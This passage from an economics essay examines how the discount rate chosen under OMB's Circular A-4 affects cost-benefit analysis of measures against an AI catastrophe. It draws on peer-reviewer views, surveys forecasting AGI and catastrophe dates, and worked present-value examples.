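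The American Chemistry Council proposed a multiplier of 1.4. At that level, the measure's benefits in year 30 would still be about 1.2 times its costs. Other critics, including James Broughel and the American Petroleum Institute, argued that people save about 80 percent of additional income from capital. OMB answered that a savings rate that high would make the multiplier infinite in the standard models, and that evidence from the housing collapse of 2006 to 2009 suggests people save 20 to 40 percent.

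An agency could still add a shadow-price calculation to the required results at 3 and 7 percent, since Circular A-4 (2003) also calls this the preferred method.

### The peer review of 2023

Nine experts reviewed the draft (Cordes says eight, but OMB and Blomquist both count nine). Blomquist quotes each of them on the discount rate in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*. Their recommendations differed less than the public dispute might suggest.

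| Reviewer | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Joseph Aldy | A lower main rate is reasonable, but agencies should show more than one |
| Glenn Blomquist | At least 3.4 percent (twice the draft's rate), plus an alternative |
| Cary Coglianese | Several rates, possibly including 3 percent for comparison with older analyses |
| Joseph Cordes | 3 percent, with 2 percent as a lower value and 4 or 5 percent as an upper one |
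| Scott Farrow | 3 percent, with tests at other rates |
| Kenneth Gillingham | 2 percent, with the shadow price of capital |
| William Pizer | 3 percent, consisting of 2 percent plus about 1 point for risk |
| Christina Romer | A riskless rate between 2 and 3 percent |
| W. Kip Viscusi | 2 percent, with 3 percent as an additional rate |

Only four of the nine reviewers named a default rate of 3 percent or more, and one of them, Pizer, reached it by adding an allowance for risk. Blomquist's claim of a near consensus on a main rate of about 3 percent therefore seems too strong. The reviewers agreed more clearly that 1.7 percent was more precise than OMB could justify and that agencies should test other rates.

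In the passages Blomquist quotes, no reviewer asked OMB to keep 7 percent, and Gillingham advised against returning to the old pair of 3 and 7. The reviewers mostly argued over the difference between 2 and 3 percent. For a catastrophe thirty years away, moving from 2 to 3 percent lowers the present value of preventing it by about a quarter, while moving from 2 to 7 percent lowers it by about three quarters.

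#### Monetary policy

Cordes, Romer and Viscusi all suspected that the Federal Reserve had held interest rates unusually low during much of the period OMB averaged. Viscusi (2025), in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, gives this as one of two reasons for also reporting results at 3 percent. He argues that 3 percent will describe the future better than 2 percent if the low rates were temporary.

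OMB replied that real interest rates had begun to fall about twenty years before the financial crisis, so the response to the crisis could not explain the decline. It also argued that monetary policy had at times kept real rates too high, because the Federal Reserve could not lower nominal rates much below zero. Later data give OMB some support. OMB's Treasury table for 2026 still lists real yields of 1.6 percent for ten years and 2.0 percent for thirty, years after the Federal Reserve ended its near-zero rates.

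OMB thought its estimate might be slightly too high for other reasons. Savers pay tax on Treasury interest, for example, so they keep less than the full yield. Long-term bonds also pay a little extra because their prices can fall before they mature. OMB did not correct for either effect because it expected the corrections to introduce new errors.

#### One rate or several

Viscusi also favored adding 3 percent because agencies had used that rate for two decades, so keeping it would let readers compare new analyses with old ones. He thought a circular that reported several rates would last longer, because an administration with different views could still use the results. In his 2025 epilogue he again asks for multiple rates in the next revision.

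OMB answered that its shadow prices already produced up to three sets of results, and that combining them with two or three discount rates would produce six or nine. It preferred that agencies publish the undiscounted costs and benefits for each year, so that readers could apply any rate. Romer had also asked for yearly figures. These figures would be especially useful for a rule on AI catastrophe, because a reader could change the expected date of the harm as well as the rate.

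Viscusi also warns that citing OMB's guidance may not be enough to defend a rule in court, and that an agency needs strong economic evidence for the rate it uses. He wrote this about the draft, but the warning seems to apply equally to an agency that rejects a long-term safety rule because of its result at 7 percent.

### Kenkel and the case for opportunity cost

Some commenters, including the economist Don Kenkel, Kenneth Watson and a group of 29 business organizations, wanted OMB to keep the return to private capital as its main guide. They were concerned about opportunity cost, the value of what else the money could have done. If companies can earn 7 percent on their investments, a rule that returns less appears to make society poorer.

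In the example above, $100 million invested at 7 percent would grow to $761 million by year thirty. The rule prevents $300 million of harm in that year, so on these numbers society would do better to invest the money and compensate the victims.

OMB replied that the argument assumes a rule's whole cost comes out of investment, when some of it falls on consumption. OMB also said that private investments are much riskier than Treasury securities, and that part of their return compensates investors for that risk. Another part may come from market power or from costs that companies impose on others, such as pollution.

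The shadow price of capital already includes the opportunity cost of the investment a rule displaces. It doesn't include the assumption that someone would have reinvested all the proceeds until the year of the harm. A government could set up a fund to reinvest them, but critics would need to show that this fund is the real alternative to the rule. Even then, the fund could compensate people for lost property but not for their own deaths in a catastrophe.

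According to OMB's summary, Kenkel also thought OMB should consider the interest people pay on credit cards, payday loans and mortgages. Blomquist wrote in his review that many people face interest rates far above 1.7 percent, and that a rate for all of society should include them. Other commenters cited studies of choices by retiring soldiers and used-car buyers, some of which imply discount rates of 20 or even 54 percent.

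OMB replied that lenders charge more partly because some borrowers never repay, so a credit card rate does not show how much people value the present over the future. High rates in the other studies might result from mistakes or poor information. OMB added that the price of a safe investment is informative even if many people do not own one. Most households hold Treasury securities only indirectly, for instance through pension funds.

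Kenkel also asked for results at more than one rate and pointed to the Gates Foundation's guidelines for health projects. Those guidelines recommend 3 percent and a second rate tied to economic growth (2.2 percent for advanced economies). Both are close to OMB's estimates of the consumption rate, so this example is a reason to test several rates, but not a reason to include 7 percent.

Romer and the economist Joshua Rauh objected that investors accept a lower yield on Treasury securities because they can sell them easily. Nobody can sell a lower risk of death, so perhaps agencies should discount safety benefits at a higher rate. OMB answered that estimates of what people will pay for safety already reflect this, since people know they cannot resell it. Raising the discount rate as well would count the same disadvantage twice.

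### Why agencies discount lives

The reasons given so far for discounting concern money, and they apply less obviously to lives. A death in 2046 is as bad for the person who dies as a death today. Agencies nevertheless discount the dollar value of lives saved and, in analyses without dollar values, the number of lives saved.

A well-known argument for doing so comes from Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin, in *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects* (1983). Suppose a program costs $100 million and saves 100 lives whenever the government carries it out. An analyst who discounts costs at 3 percent but does not discount lives will find the following:

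- If the program starts now, each life saved costs $1 million.
- If it starts in ten years, the cost is worth $74.4 million today, or $744,000 per life.
- If it starts in fifty years, the cost is worth $22.8 million today, or $228,000 per life.

If the analyst discounts costs at 3 percent but doesn't discount lives, waiting always makes the program look better, so the government would never start it. If the analyst also discounts lives at 3 percent, the cost per life stays at $1 million whenever the program starts, and delay has no advantage. OMB uses this argument in Circular A-4 (2003). It adds that although a saved life cannot be invested, the money that would have saved it can be, and might save more lives later.

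Keeler and Cretin's argument holds only if the government can run the same program at any date with the same effect. That describes vaccination or road repair better than protection against an AI catastrophe. A safeguard that arrives after the catastrophe saves nobody, and no one knows the date in advance, so each year of delay lowers the expected number of lives saved. An analyst who includes that loss may find that acting now is better even without discounting lives. The argument also does not establish whether the common rate should be 2, 3 or 7 percent.

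In *Environmental Regulation, Cost-Benefit Analysis, and the Discounting of Human Lives* (1999), Richard Revesz, a law professor who later led OIRA during the 2023 revision, distinguishes harm that appears later in a living person's life from harm to people not yet born. He accepts discounting the first kind, such as a cancer that may develop twenty years after someone breathes in a toxic substance, because one person is weighing their own present against their own future. He thinks agencies undervalue such deaths in other ways, though. He objects to discounting harm to people not yet born because the analyst is then giving some people less weight than others.

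Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown, has objected to discounting lives since the late 1990s on broader grounds. She argues that discounting makes sense for money because people can invest it, but that discounting lives assumes they are a kind of money. She also questions the date analysts assign to the benefit. A person who escapes a toxic exposure is safer from that day on, so the benefit arguably begins then rather than in the year cancer would have killed them.

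Most of the people who would die in an AI catastrophe in twenty or thirty years are alive now, so Revesz's objection about future generations does not apply to them. A woman who is 30 today will be 50 in 2046, and she can weigh a safer 2046 against other things she might buy this year.

Heinzerling's objection that a life is not an investment applies whether or not the person has been born. But it is partly an objection to pricing lives at all. When an agency discounts the value of a statistical life (VSL), it is discounting what people would pay for a small cut in risk, which is money they could save or spend on something else. Someone who rejects the VSL will reasonably find this answer unsatisfying.

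Her argument about dates is weaker here than for toxic substances. A person exposed to a carcinogen carries the risk from then on, but a safeguard installed in 2027 against a catastrophe in 2046 does not reduce anyone's risk of dying in 2027. People may still feel relieved in 2027, and an agency could count that relief separately if it had evidence of its value.

The best justification for discounting the lives of people alive now is their own willingness to trade present consumption for future safety, which supports the consumption rate of 2 or 3 percent. A 7 percent rate is not justified for their lives, because the return on a company's investments is weak evidence of how people value their own future safety. If a rule displaces investment, the analyst can adjust its costs with the shadow price of capital.

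## Estimating when an AI catastrophe would occur

How much the discount rate matters for a measure depends on how the measure's risk reduction is spread over future years. No AI catastrophe has happened, so this timing has to be estimated from forecasts.

### Arrival, catastrophe and risk reduction

Most published forecasts predict when AI will gain some capability. The analyst needs to know when a catastrophe would follow and in which years the measure under review would lower the risk. Suppose that AI systems capable of seizing weapons and power grids arrive in 2035, that one of them would kill billions of people in 2041, and that a testing rule issued in 2027 starts catching such systems in 2030. The rule's benefit would come in 2041. The arrival date matters only because it helps predict when the catastrophe would occur, and the analyst needs the rule's starting date because the rule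 can't prevent a catastrophe before then.

The lag between the arrival of powerful AI and a catastrophe could be short or very long. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe scenarios in which a sufficiently powerful AI with goals that conflict with ours causes extinction as soon as it takes control. In others, extinction comes later, either through a chance event after the danger has grown unnoticed or because the AI gains new information or a new ability. The lag also depends on whether AI systems that design better AI systems would set off very fast progress, often called an intelligence explosion. The 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about how likely this is and when it would happen. A ten-year lag lowers the present value of preventing the harm by 18 percent at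 a 2 percent discount rate and by about half at 7 percent.

The value of a safeguard also depends on when it starts working and how long it lasts. If the risk falls evenly over 30 years and a safeguard takes five years to start working, it misses a sixth of the risk. The loss in present value is larger, at 21 percent with a 2 percent discount rate and 33 percent with a 7 percent rate, because discounting reduces the value of early benefits least. A test designed for today's AI systems may be useless in ten years, in which case its benefits fall only within those ten years, even if the risk continues for a century.

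Other measures only postpone a catastrophe. If a pause in AI development moves a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe from year 5 to year 15, the profile has a reduction in risk in year 5 and an equal increase in year 15. For each dollar of expected harm, the delay is worth $0.16 at a 2 percent discount rate and $0.35 at 7 percent, so the higher rate increases the measure's estimated value.

### Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

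The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI) conducted from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

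The median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that it does gives an overall chance of AGI of roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The overall chance reaches one half in about 2057.

The institute's definition of AGI is also demanding. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. An AI that was superb at hacking and biology but mediocre at tax law would not qualify. It might still be very dangerous, so a catastrophe could come before AGI as the institute defines it.

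The experts may also underestimate the pace of AI progress. METR, a research organization, measures the length of the software tasks an AI model can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent success. While the survey was still open, METR recorded 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, about twice the best figure when the survey began.

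In September 2026, the research project AI Impacts published a larger survey, conducted in December 2024, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and that about 10 percent replied. Employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at such venues.

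AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave even odds of this happening by 2042. The date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. When AI Impacts instead asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date was 2098. The two events sound nearly the same, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. If an analyst treated 2042 and 2098 as two possible dates of harm, the present values would differ by a factor of 3 at a 2 percent discount rate and 44 at 7 percent.

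This problem has come up before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, mentions a gap of more than 69 years between the answers to similar questions in the 2023 survey. For an earlier round, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions and reporting a range instead of the median. This method gave full automation a 20 percent chance of becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

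Other forecasts are much earlier. Growiec and Prettner collect dates for transformative AI, which they define as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. They list 2027, from a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and colleagues, and 2032, the median forecast in April 2026 on Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

| Forecasters | When they answered or published | What they were dating | Central date |
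|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2025 | Transformative AI | 2027 |
| Metaculus | April 2026 | Transformative AI | 2032 |
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| Superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute panel | April and May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Experts on the same panel | April and May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
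| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | December 2024 | Full automation of every occupation | 2098 |

### Forecasts of catastrophe by a given year

The most useful figures for discounting come from LEAP's next survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Panelists gave the probability of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. They answered for two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these answers for the median expert:

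| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08 percent | 1 percent |
| 2050 | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| 2100 | 2 percent | 10 percent |

Total risk through 2100 is five times as large with rapid progress as with slow progress, but its timing changes little. In both scenarios, half of the risk comes after 2050. The share that comes by 2030 is 4 percent with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid progress.

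To get an overall probability, the analyst still has to decide how likely each scenario is. The panel's threshold of 10 percent of humanity is about 800 million people, but Shulman and Thornley's definition requires 5 billion deaths, so the panel's probabilities include events that are too small for Shulman and Thornley's calculation.

Shulman and Thornley rely on two older estimates that appear often in this literature. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI at 10 percent over the next century. He multiplied the chance of human-level AI by 2120 (50 percent) by the chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives (20 percent). In 2021, Joseph Carlsmith estimated a risk of more than 10 percent before 2070. That is a similar risk over half the time, so his average yearly risk is about twice Ord's. Both estimates cover existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent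 collapse of humanity's prospects that some people survive, so an analyst can't assume that everyone dies in every such case.

Many well-known estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe don't specify a time period. In the survey published in 2026, researchers gave a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the question from the 2023 round, which refers only to "future AI advances," with no time limit. AI Impacts has also used a version limited to the next 100 years, and according to its *FAQ*, the different versions got similar answers in 2023. Researchers may expect nearly all the risk to fall within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit. Either way, an analyst cannot use these answers to divide the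 risk among decades.

The figures that prominent people mention in interviews also lack dates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists about 20 percent for Elon Musk, 10 to 25 percent for Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and 10 to 20 percent for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton called such numbers wild guesses.

A few people do give dates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These are personal opinions, and other researchers disagree sharply. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050, three mathematics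 professors in Gothenburg answered 60 to 80 percent. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that others thought the risk was low, and a third group thought too little was known to estimate it. No broad survey in 2026 seems to give a dated probability for extinction alone.

Some forecasts with dates concern much smaller events. The median LEAP expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk for 2025 to 2030 and gave 18 of them more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or losses over $100 billion. Multiplying these probabilities by billions of deaths would greatly exaggerate the benefit of a safety measure. Unlike the other surveys,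 this study also includes the experts' estimates for a world with practical safeguards, where only 5 risks exceed 10 percent. An analyst would need the same comparison, year by year, for much larger catastrophes.

### Skeptics of near-term risk

Some people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe still expect it to become very capable. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of whom were superforecasters, in April and May 2023. Both groups thought it very likely (88 and 90 percent) that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. But after eight weeks of reading and discussion, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics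 put it at 0.12 percent.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The two groups gave similar probabilities, 40 and 30 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, but the skeptics spread this risk much more evenly over the period. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the average discount factor over 1,000 years is 0.05, so a 30 percent risk spread evenly over that period has the same present value as a 1.5 percent risk of immediate harm. At 7 percent, the average factor is 0.014 and the equivalent immediate risk is 0.4 percent.

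The skeptics expected a long delay because the world usually changes slowly, some tasks may need people for a long time, and killing everyone would be difficult even for an advanced AI. They also doubted long chains of theoretical argument and wanted to see dangerous behavior demonstrated. They said such demonstrations would change their minds, which makes their 2023 estimates less reliable today.

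Superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament had been even less worried about the near future. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that they put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.01 percent by 2030 and 2.13 percent by 2100, so less than half a percent of the total risk through 2100 came by 2030.

Other critics object to the surveys themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he told Scientific American that many questions took the existential-risk view for granted. This is a reasonable worry about how probable respondents said a catastrophe was, but it is less clear that the wording would make them expect one sooner.

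### Three timing profiles

With forecasts this far apart, an analyst should test more than one profile. The simplest approach is to spread the measure's risk reduction evenly over a fixed number of years. The average discount factor is then the sum of the yearly factors divided by the number of years. For n years at rate r, this equals

(1 − 1/(1 + r)^n) / (n × r)

Multiplying the undiscounted benefit by this average gives its present value. The table shows the averages for 10, 30 and 100 years. The last row uses the median LEAP expert's answers for rapid progress, with 10 percent of the reduction spread over 2027 to 2030, 40 percent over 2031 to 2050 and 50 percent over 2051 to 2100.

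| Timing profile | 2 percent | 3 percent | 7 percent | Value at 2 percent relative to 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over 10 years | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.3 times |
| Even over 30 years | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 1.8 times |
| Even over 100 years | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 3.0 times |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 2.2 times |

The 10-year profile suits an analyst who shares Hubinger's view or is evaluating a safeguard that will soon be obsolete. The 30-year profile suits one who expects transformative AI in the 2030s or 2040s and most of the danger soon afterward. The 100-year profile corresponds roughly to Ord's estimate. The LEAP experts' answers fall between the 30-year and 100-year profiles, and their answers for slow progress give almost the same averages (0.58, 0.47 and 0.25). An analyst who doesn't know which scenario is more likely can therefore still estimate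 the effect of the discount rate fairly well. The calculation assumes that the measure lowers the risk by the same proportion every year.

The choice of discount rate matters less when the harm could occur in any of many years. If the harm is certain to occur in year 30, its present value at 2 percent is 4.2 times its value at 7 percent. If it is equally likely to occur in any of the first 30 years, the ratio is 1.8. Harm in the early years keeps most of its value at either rate, and at 7 percent those years account for most of the total.

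### A constant yearly risk

Another simple assumption is that the risk never ends and is the same every year. Let h be the hazard, the chance of a catastrophe in any year if none has happened before. A catastrophe in year t requires t − 1 years without one, so its probability is h × (1 − h)^(t − 1). Multiplying by the discount factor and adding up all future years gives

h/(1 + r) + h(1 − h)/(1 + r)^2 + h(1 − h)^2/(1 + r)^3 + ...

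Each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1 − h)/(1 + r). The sum of such a series is its first term divided by one minus that multiplier. One minus the multiplier is (h + r)/(1 + r), so the sum simplifies to

h / (h + r)

For a measure that removes the whole risk, the average discount factor depends on how the yearly risk compares with the discount rate. If the two are equal, a dollar of harm at the unknown date is worth 50 cents today, on average. If the yearly risk is much higher than the rate, the catastrophe will probably come before discounting has much effect, and the factor is close to 1. If the risk is much lower than the rate, most of the harm is so far in the future that it has little present value.

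| Yearly risk | 2 percent | 3 percent | 7 percent | Value at 2 percent relative to 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 1.4 times |
| 1 percent | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 2.7 times |
| 0.1 percent | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.014 | 3.4 times |

The ratio in the last column never exceeds 3.5 (7 divided by 2), however low the risk. For harm on a fixed date, the ratio grows without limit as the date moves further away.

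Most measures remove only part of the risk, so the analyst has to apply the formula with and without the measure and subtract. Suppose a measure permanently lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. At a 2 percent discount rate, the factor falls from 0.333 to 0.310, a gain of 0.023 for each dollar of harm. At 7 percent, the gain is 0.011. Taking a tenth of 0.333 would give 0.033, which is too high because some of the catastrophes that the measure prevents in one year happen later instead.

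Assuming a constant risk simplifies the calculation but is probably wrong for AI. Shulman and Thornley use this assumption to convert Ord's combined estimate for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war from 17 percent over a century to 1.85 percent per decade. Ord's 10 percent for AI alone becomes about 1.05 percent per decade, or 0.1 percent per year. They acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away, which would make the risk in this decade lower than average, but they think better preparation in later decades partly offsets this.

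### Common errors in dating the harm

Assigning a century's risk to a single year is an error. If a measure's risk reduction is spread evenly over 100 years, the average discount factor at 7 percent is 0.14. An analyst who dates all the harm to year 50 uses a factor of 0.034 and gets about a quarter of the correct value. Using year 100 makes the result more than 120 times too small, and using year 1 makes it 6.5 times too large. At 2 percent, using year 50 makes the result only 14 percent too low.

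Treating the median arrival date of AGI as the date of the catastrophe ignores the lag between the two and replaces a wide range of dates with one. For the LEAP experts' median of 2050, the discount factor at 7 percent is 0.20. Using their full range (a quarter of the probability by 2039, a quarter from 2040 to 2050, a quarter from 2051 to 2065 and the rest by 2100) gives 0.27, about a third more, even with no lag. At 2 percent the two methods give nearly the same answer, 0.62 and 0.61.

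Analysts worried about the next few years may also leave out scenarios in which the risk comes late. In the LEAP profile for rapid progress, half of the risk comes after 2050. That half makes up a third of the present value at a 2 percent discount rate but only a tenth at 7 percent. Leaving it out lowers the ratio of the value at 2 percent to the value at 7 percent from 2.2 to 1.6, which makes the choice of rate seem less important than it is.

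## Calculating the present value at each rate

The example below shows how the discount rates and timing profiles combine. The program is hypothetical, and its four inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration, not estimates of a real safety measure's cost or effect.

| Input | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Cost | $100 billion, all at the start |
| Total cut in the probability of catastrophe | 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000 |
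| Deaths if the catastrophe happens | All 340 million Americans |
| VSL | $10 million |

The program saves 340 million × 1/10,000 = 34,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million each, that is a benefit of $340 billion before discounting, or 3.4 times the cost. Per person, the program costs about $294 and removes a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, which is worth $1,000 at this VSL.

A VSL of $10 million is slightly cautious, because OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) gives a range of $10 million to $12 million for agencies' central estimates in 2022. The example also leaves out deaths abroad, lost property and later generations, and it holds the population and the VSL constant over time.

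### The whole benefit in one year

Suppose first that the catastrophe could happen only in one known year. If that is year 10, the $340 billion benefit is worth $279 billion today at 2 percent, $253 billion at 3 percent and $173 billion at 7 percent, so the program passes at every rate. If it is year 30, the benefit is worth $188 billion, $140 billion and $45 billion at the same rates. The program still passes at 2 and 3 percent, but at 7 percent the benefit is less than half the cost.

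The latest year in which the program breaks even is the t that solves

340 / (1 + r)^t = 100

Rearranging gives (1 + r)^t = 3.4, so t = ln(3.4) / ln(1 + r). That is about 62 years at 2 percent, 41 years at 3 percent and 18 years at 7 percent. At each rate, the program fails the cost-benefit test if the catastrophe would come later than that.

The formula uses only one fact about the program, its ratio of undiscounted benefits to costs, so the same calculation works for any measure with an up-front cost and a benefit that falls in a single year.

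| Undiscounted benefits relative to costs | Fails after, at 2 percent | Fails after, at 3 percent | Fails after, at 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 35 years | 23 years | 10 years |
| 3.4 times (the example) | 62 years | 41 years | 18 years |
| 10 times | 116 years | 78 years | 34 years |
| 100 times | 233 years | 156 years | 68 years |

Doubling the estimated benefit allows a measure to pass a cost-benefit test when the harm is 35 years further away at a 2 percent discount rate, but only 10 years further away at 7 percent. At 7 percent, even a measure whose undiscounted benefits are a hundred times its costs fails the test if the harm is 70 years away.

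### The benefit spread over many years

Nobody knows the year, so a more realistic calculation uses the three profiles from the previous section, in which the risk reduction is spread evenly over 10, 30 or 100 years. Multiplying $340 billion by each profile's average discount factor gives the present value of the benefit, which can then be compared with the $100 billion cost.

| Timing profile | 2 percent | 3 percent | 7 percent | Highest rate at which the program passes |
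|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over 10 years | $305 billion | $290 billion | $239 billion | 32 percent |
| Even over 30 years | $254 billion | $222 billion | $141 billion | 11 percent |
| Even over 100 years | $147 billion | $107 billion | $49 billion | 3.3 percent |

The program is worth its cost in every case except the 100-year profile at 7 percent. For someone who expects the danger within 30 years, the benefits exceed the cost at 2, 3 and 7 percent, and the choice of rate only changes by how much.

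At a 7 percent discount rate, the first ten years of the 30-year profile account for a third of the risk reduction and 57 percent of the present value. In the 100-year profile, 70 percent of the risk reduction comes after year 30. Those seven decades contribute 13 percent of the present value at 7 percent and almost half at 2 percent.

With the timing from the LEAP experts' answers for rapid AI progress, the benefit is worth about $202 billion at 2 percent, $165 billion at 3 percent and $93 billion at 7 percent, so the program narrowly fails at 7 percent. Raising the VSL to $12 million, the top of OMB's range, increases the benefit at 7 percent to about $112 billion, and the program passes. In the 100-year profile at 7 percent, the VSL would have to be $20.6 million for the program to pass, above the Department of Transportation's upper value of $16.5 million.

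An analyst who accepts the case for replacing the 7 percent rate with the shadow price of capital would discount at 2 percent and, assuming the entire cost displaces investment, raise that cost to $120 billion. The program then passes in all three profiles.

### Up-front and recurring costs

The discount rate matters this much because the program's entire cost comes at the start. That cost has a discount factor of 1 at any rate, so a higher rate reduces only the present value of the benefit.

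Suppose instead that the $100 billion falls in the same years as the risk reduction, and in the same proportions. For the 30-year profile, that means paying about $3.3 billion a year for 30 years. The cost and the benefit then have the same average discount factor, a, which cancels:

(340 × a) / (100 × a) = 3.4

The benefit is 3.4 times the cost at every rate and in every profile. Even the combination that failed now passes, with a benefit of $49 billion and a cost of $14 billion. The rate still affects the size of the net benefit, which over 30 years is $179 billion at 2 percent and $99 billion at 7 percent.

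Many AI safety measures probably fall between these two cases. Requiring companies to test each new model creates costs for as long as they release models, and most of the protection comes soon after each test. A research program or a more secure power grid costs more at the beginning. In the 100-year profile at 7 percent, the program passes if at most about 40 percent of its cost falls at the start and the rest follows the timing of the risk reduction.

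If the costs follow the same pattern as the benefits but come earlier, the ratio of benefits to costs depends on the lag between them. For example, a testing rule might cost the same amount every year, with each year's spending lowering the risk ten years later because the tests are slow to produce better methods. Its benefits would be 2.8 times its costs at 2 percent and 1.7 times at 7 percent. The limits of 62, 41 and 18 years apply to this lag, however long the spending continues.

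### Waiting ten years

Postponing the program by ten years lowers the present value of its cost to $82 billion at 2 percent and $51 billion at 7 percent, but the program then does nothing to reduce the risk during those ten years.

In the 30-year profile, waiting ten years lowers net benefits from $154 billion to $70 billion at 2 percent, and from $41 billion to $10 billion at 7 percent. Acting now is better at either rate unless the agency would learn something by waiting that is worth at least the difference ($84 billion or $30 billion). It might learn that a cheaper test works as well. OMB suggests analyzing such choices as options, and notes that postponing a rule's effects can be especially costly when the harm is irreversible.

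### Choosing between two programs

An agency normally compares several versions of a rule. OMB warns against ranking them by the ratio of benefits to costs, because the version with the highest ratio may not have the greatest net benefits. Suppose the agency could instead choose a smaller program that costs $10 billion and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.002 percentage points. Its undiscounted benefit is $68 billion, or 6.8 times its cost, which is twice the larger program's ratio.

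For the 100-year profile, the net benefits are as follows:

| Program | 2 percent | 3 percent | 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, $100 billion | $47 billion | $7 billion | −$51 billion |
| Smaller, $10 billion | $19 billion | $11 billion | −$0.3 billion |

Both programs pass at 2 and 3 percent, but the larger one is better at 2 percent and the smaller one at 3 percent. OMB defines a switch point as an input value at which net benefits change sign or a different alternative becomes best. An analyst who checks only whether each program passes would miss the switch between 2 and 3 percent. In the 10-year and 30-year profiles, the larger program has higher net benefits at all three rates.

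### Break-even analysis

The weakest input in the example is the reduction in probability. No one has measured how much any program lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe, so the figure of 0.01 percentage points is an assumption. Break-even analysis avoids this assumption by solving for the reduction at which benefits equal costs. The analyst then considers whether the true reduction is likely to be higher or lower.

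Circular A-4 (2003) calls for this kind of analysis (also called threshold analysis) when effects that an agency can't quantify are likely to be important. In the 2023 version, OMB added an example that fits AI well. An agency may be able to estimate the harm a catastrophic event would do but not how much a rule would change its probability. In that case, the agency can calculate how large the change would have to be for the rule's benefits to exceed its costs.

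The required cut in probability is

cost / (deaths × VSL × average discount factor)

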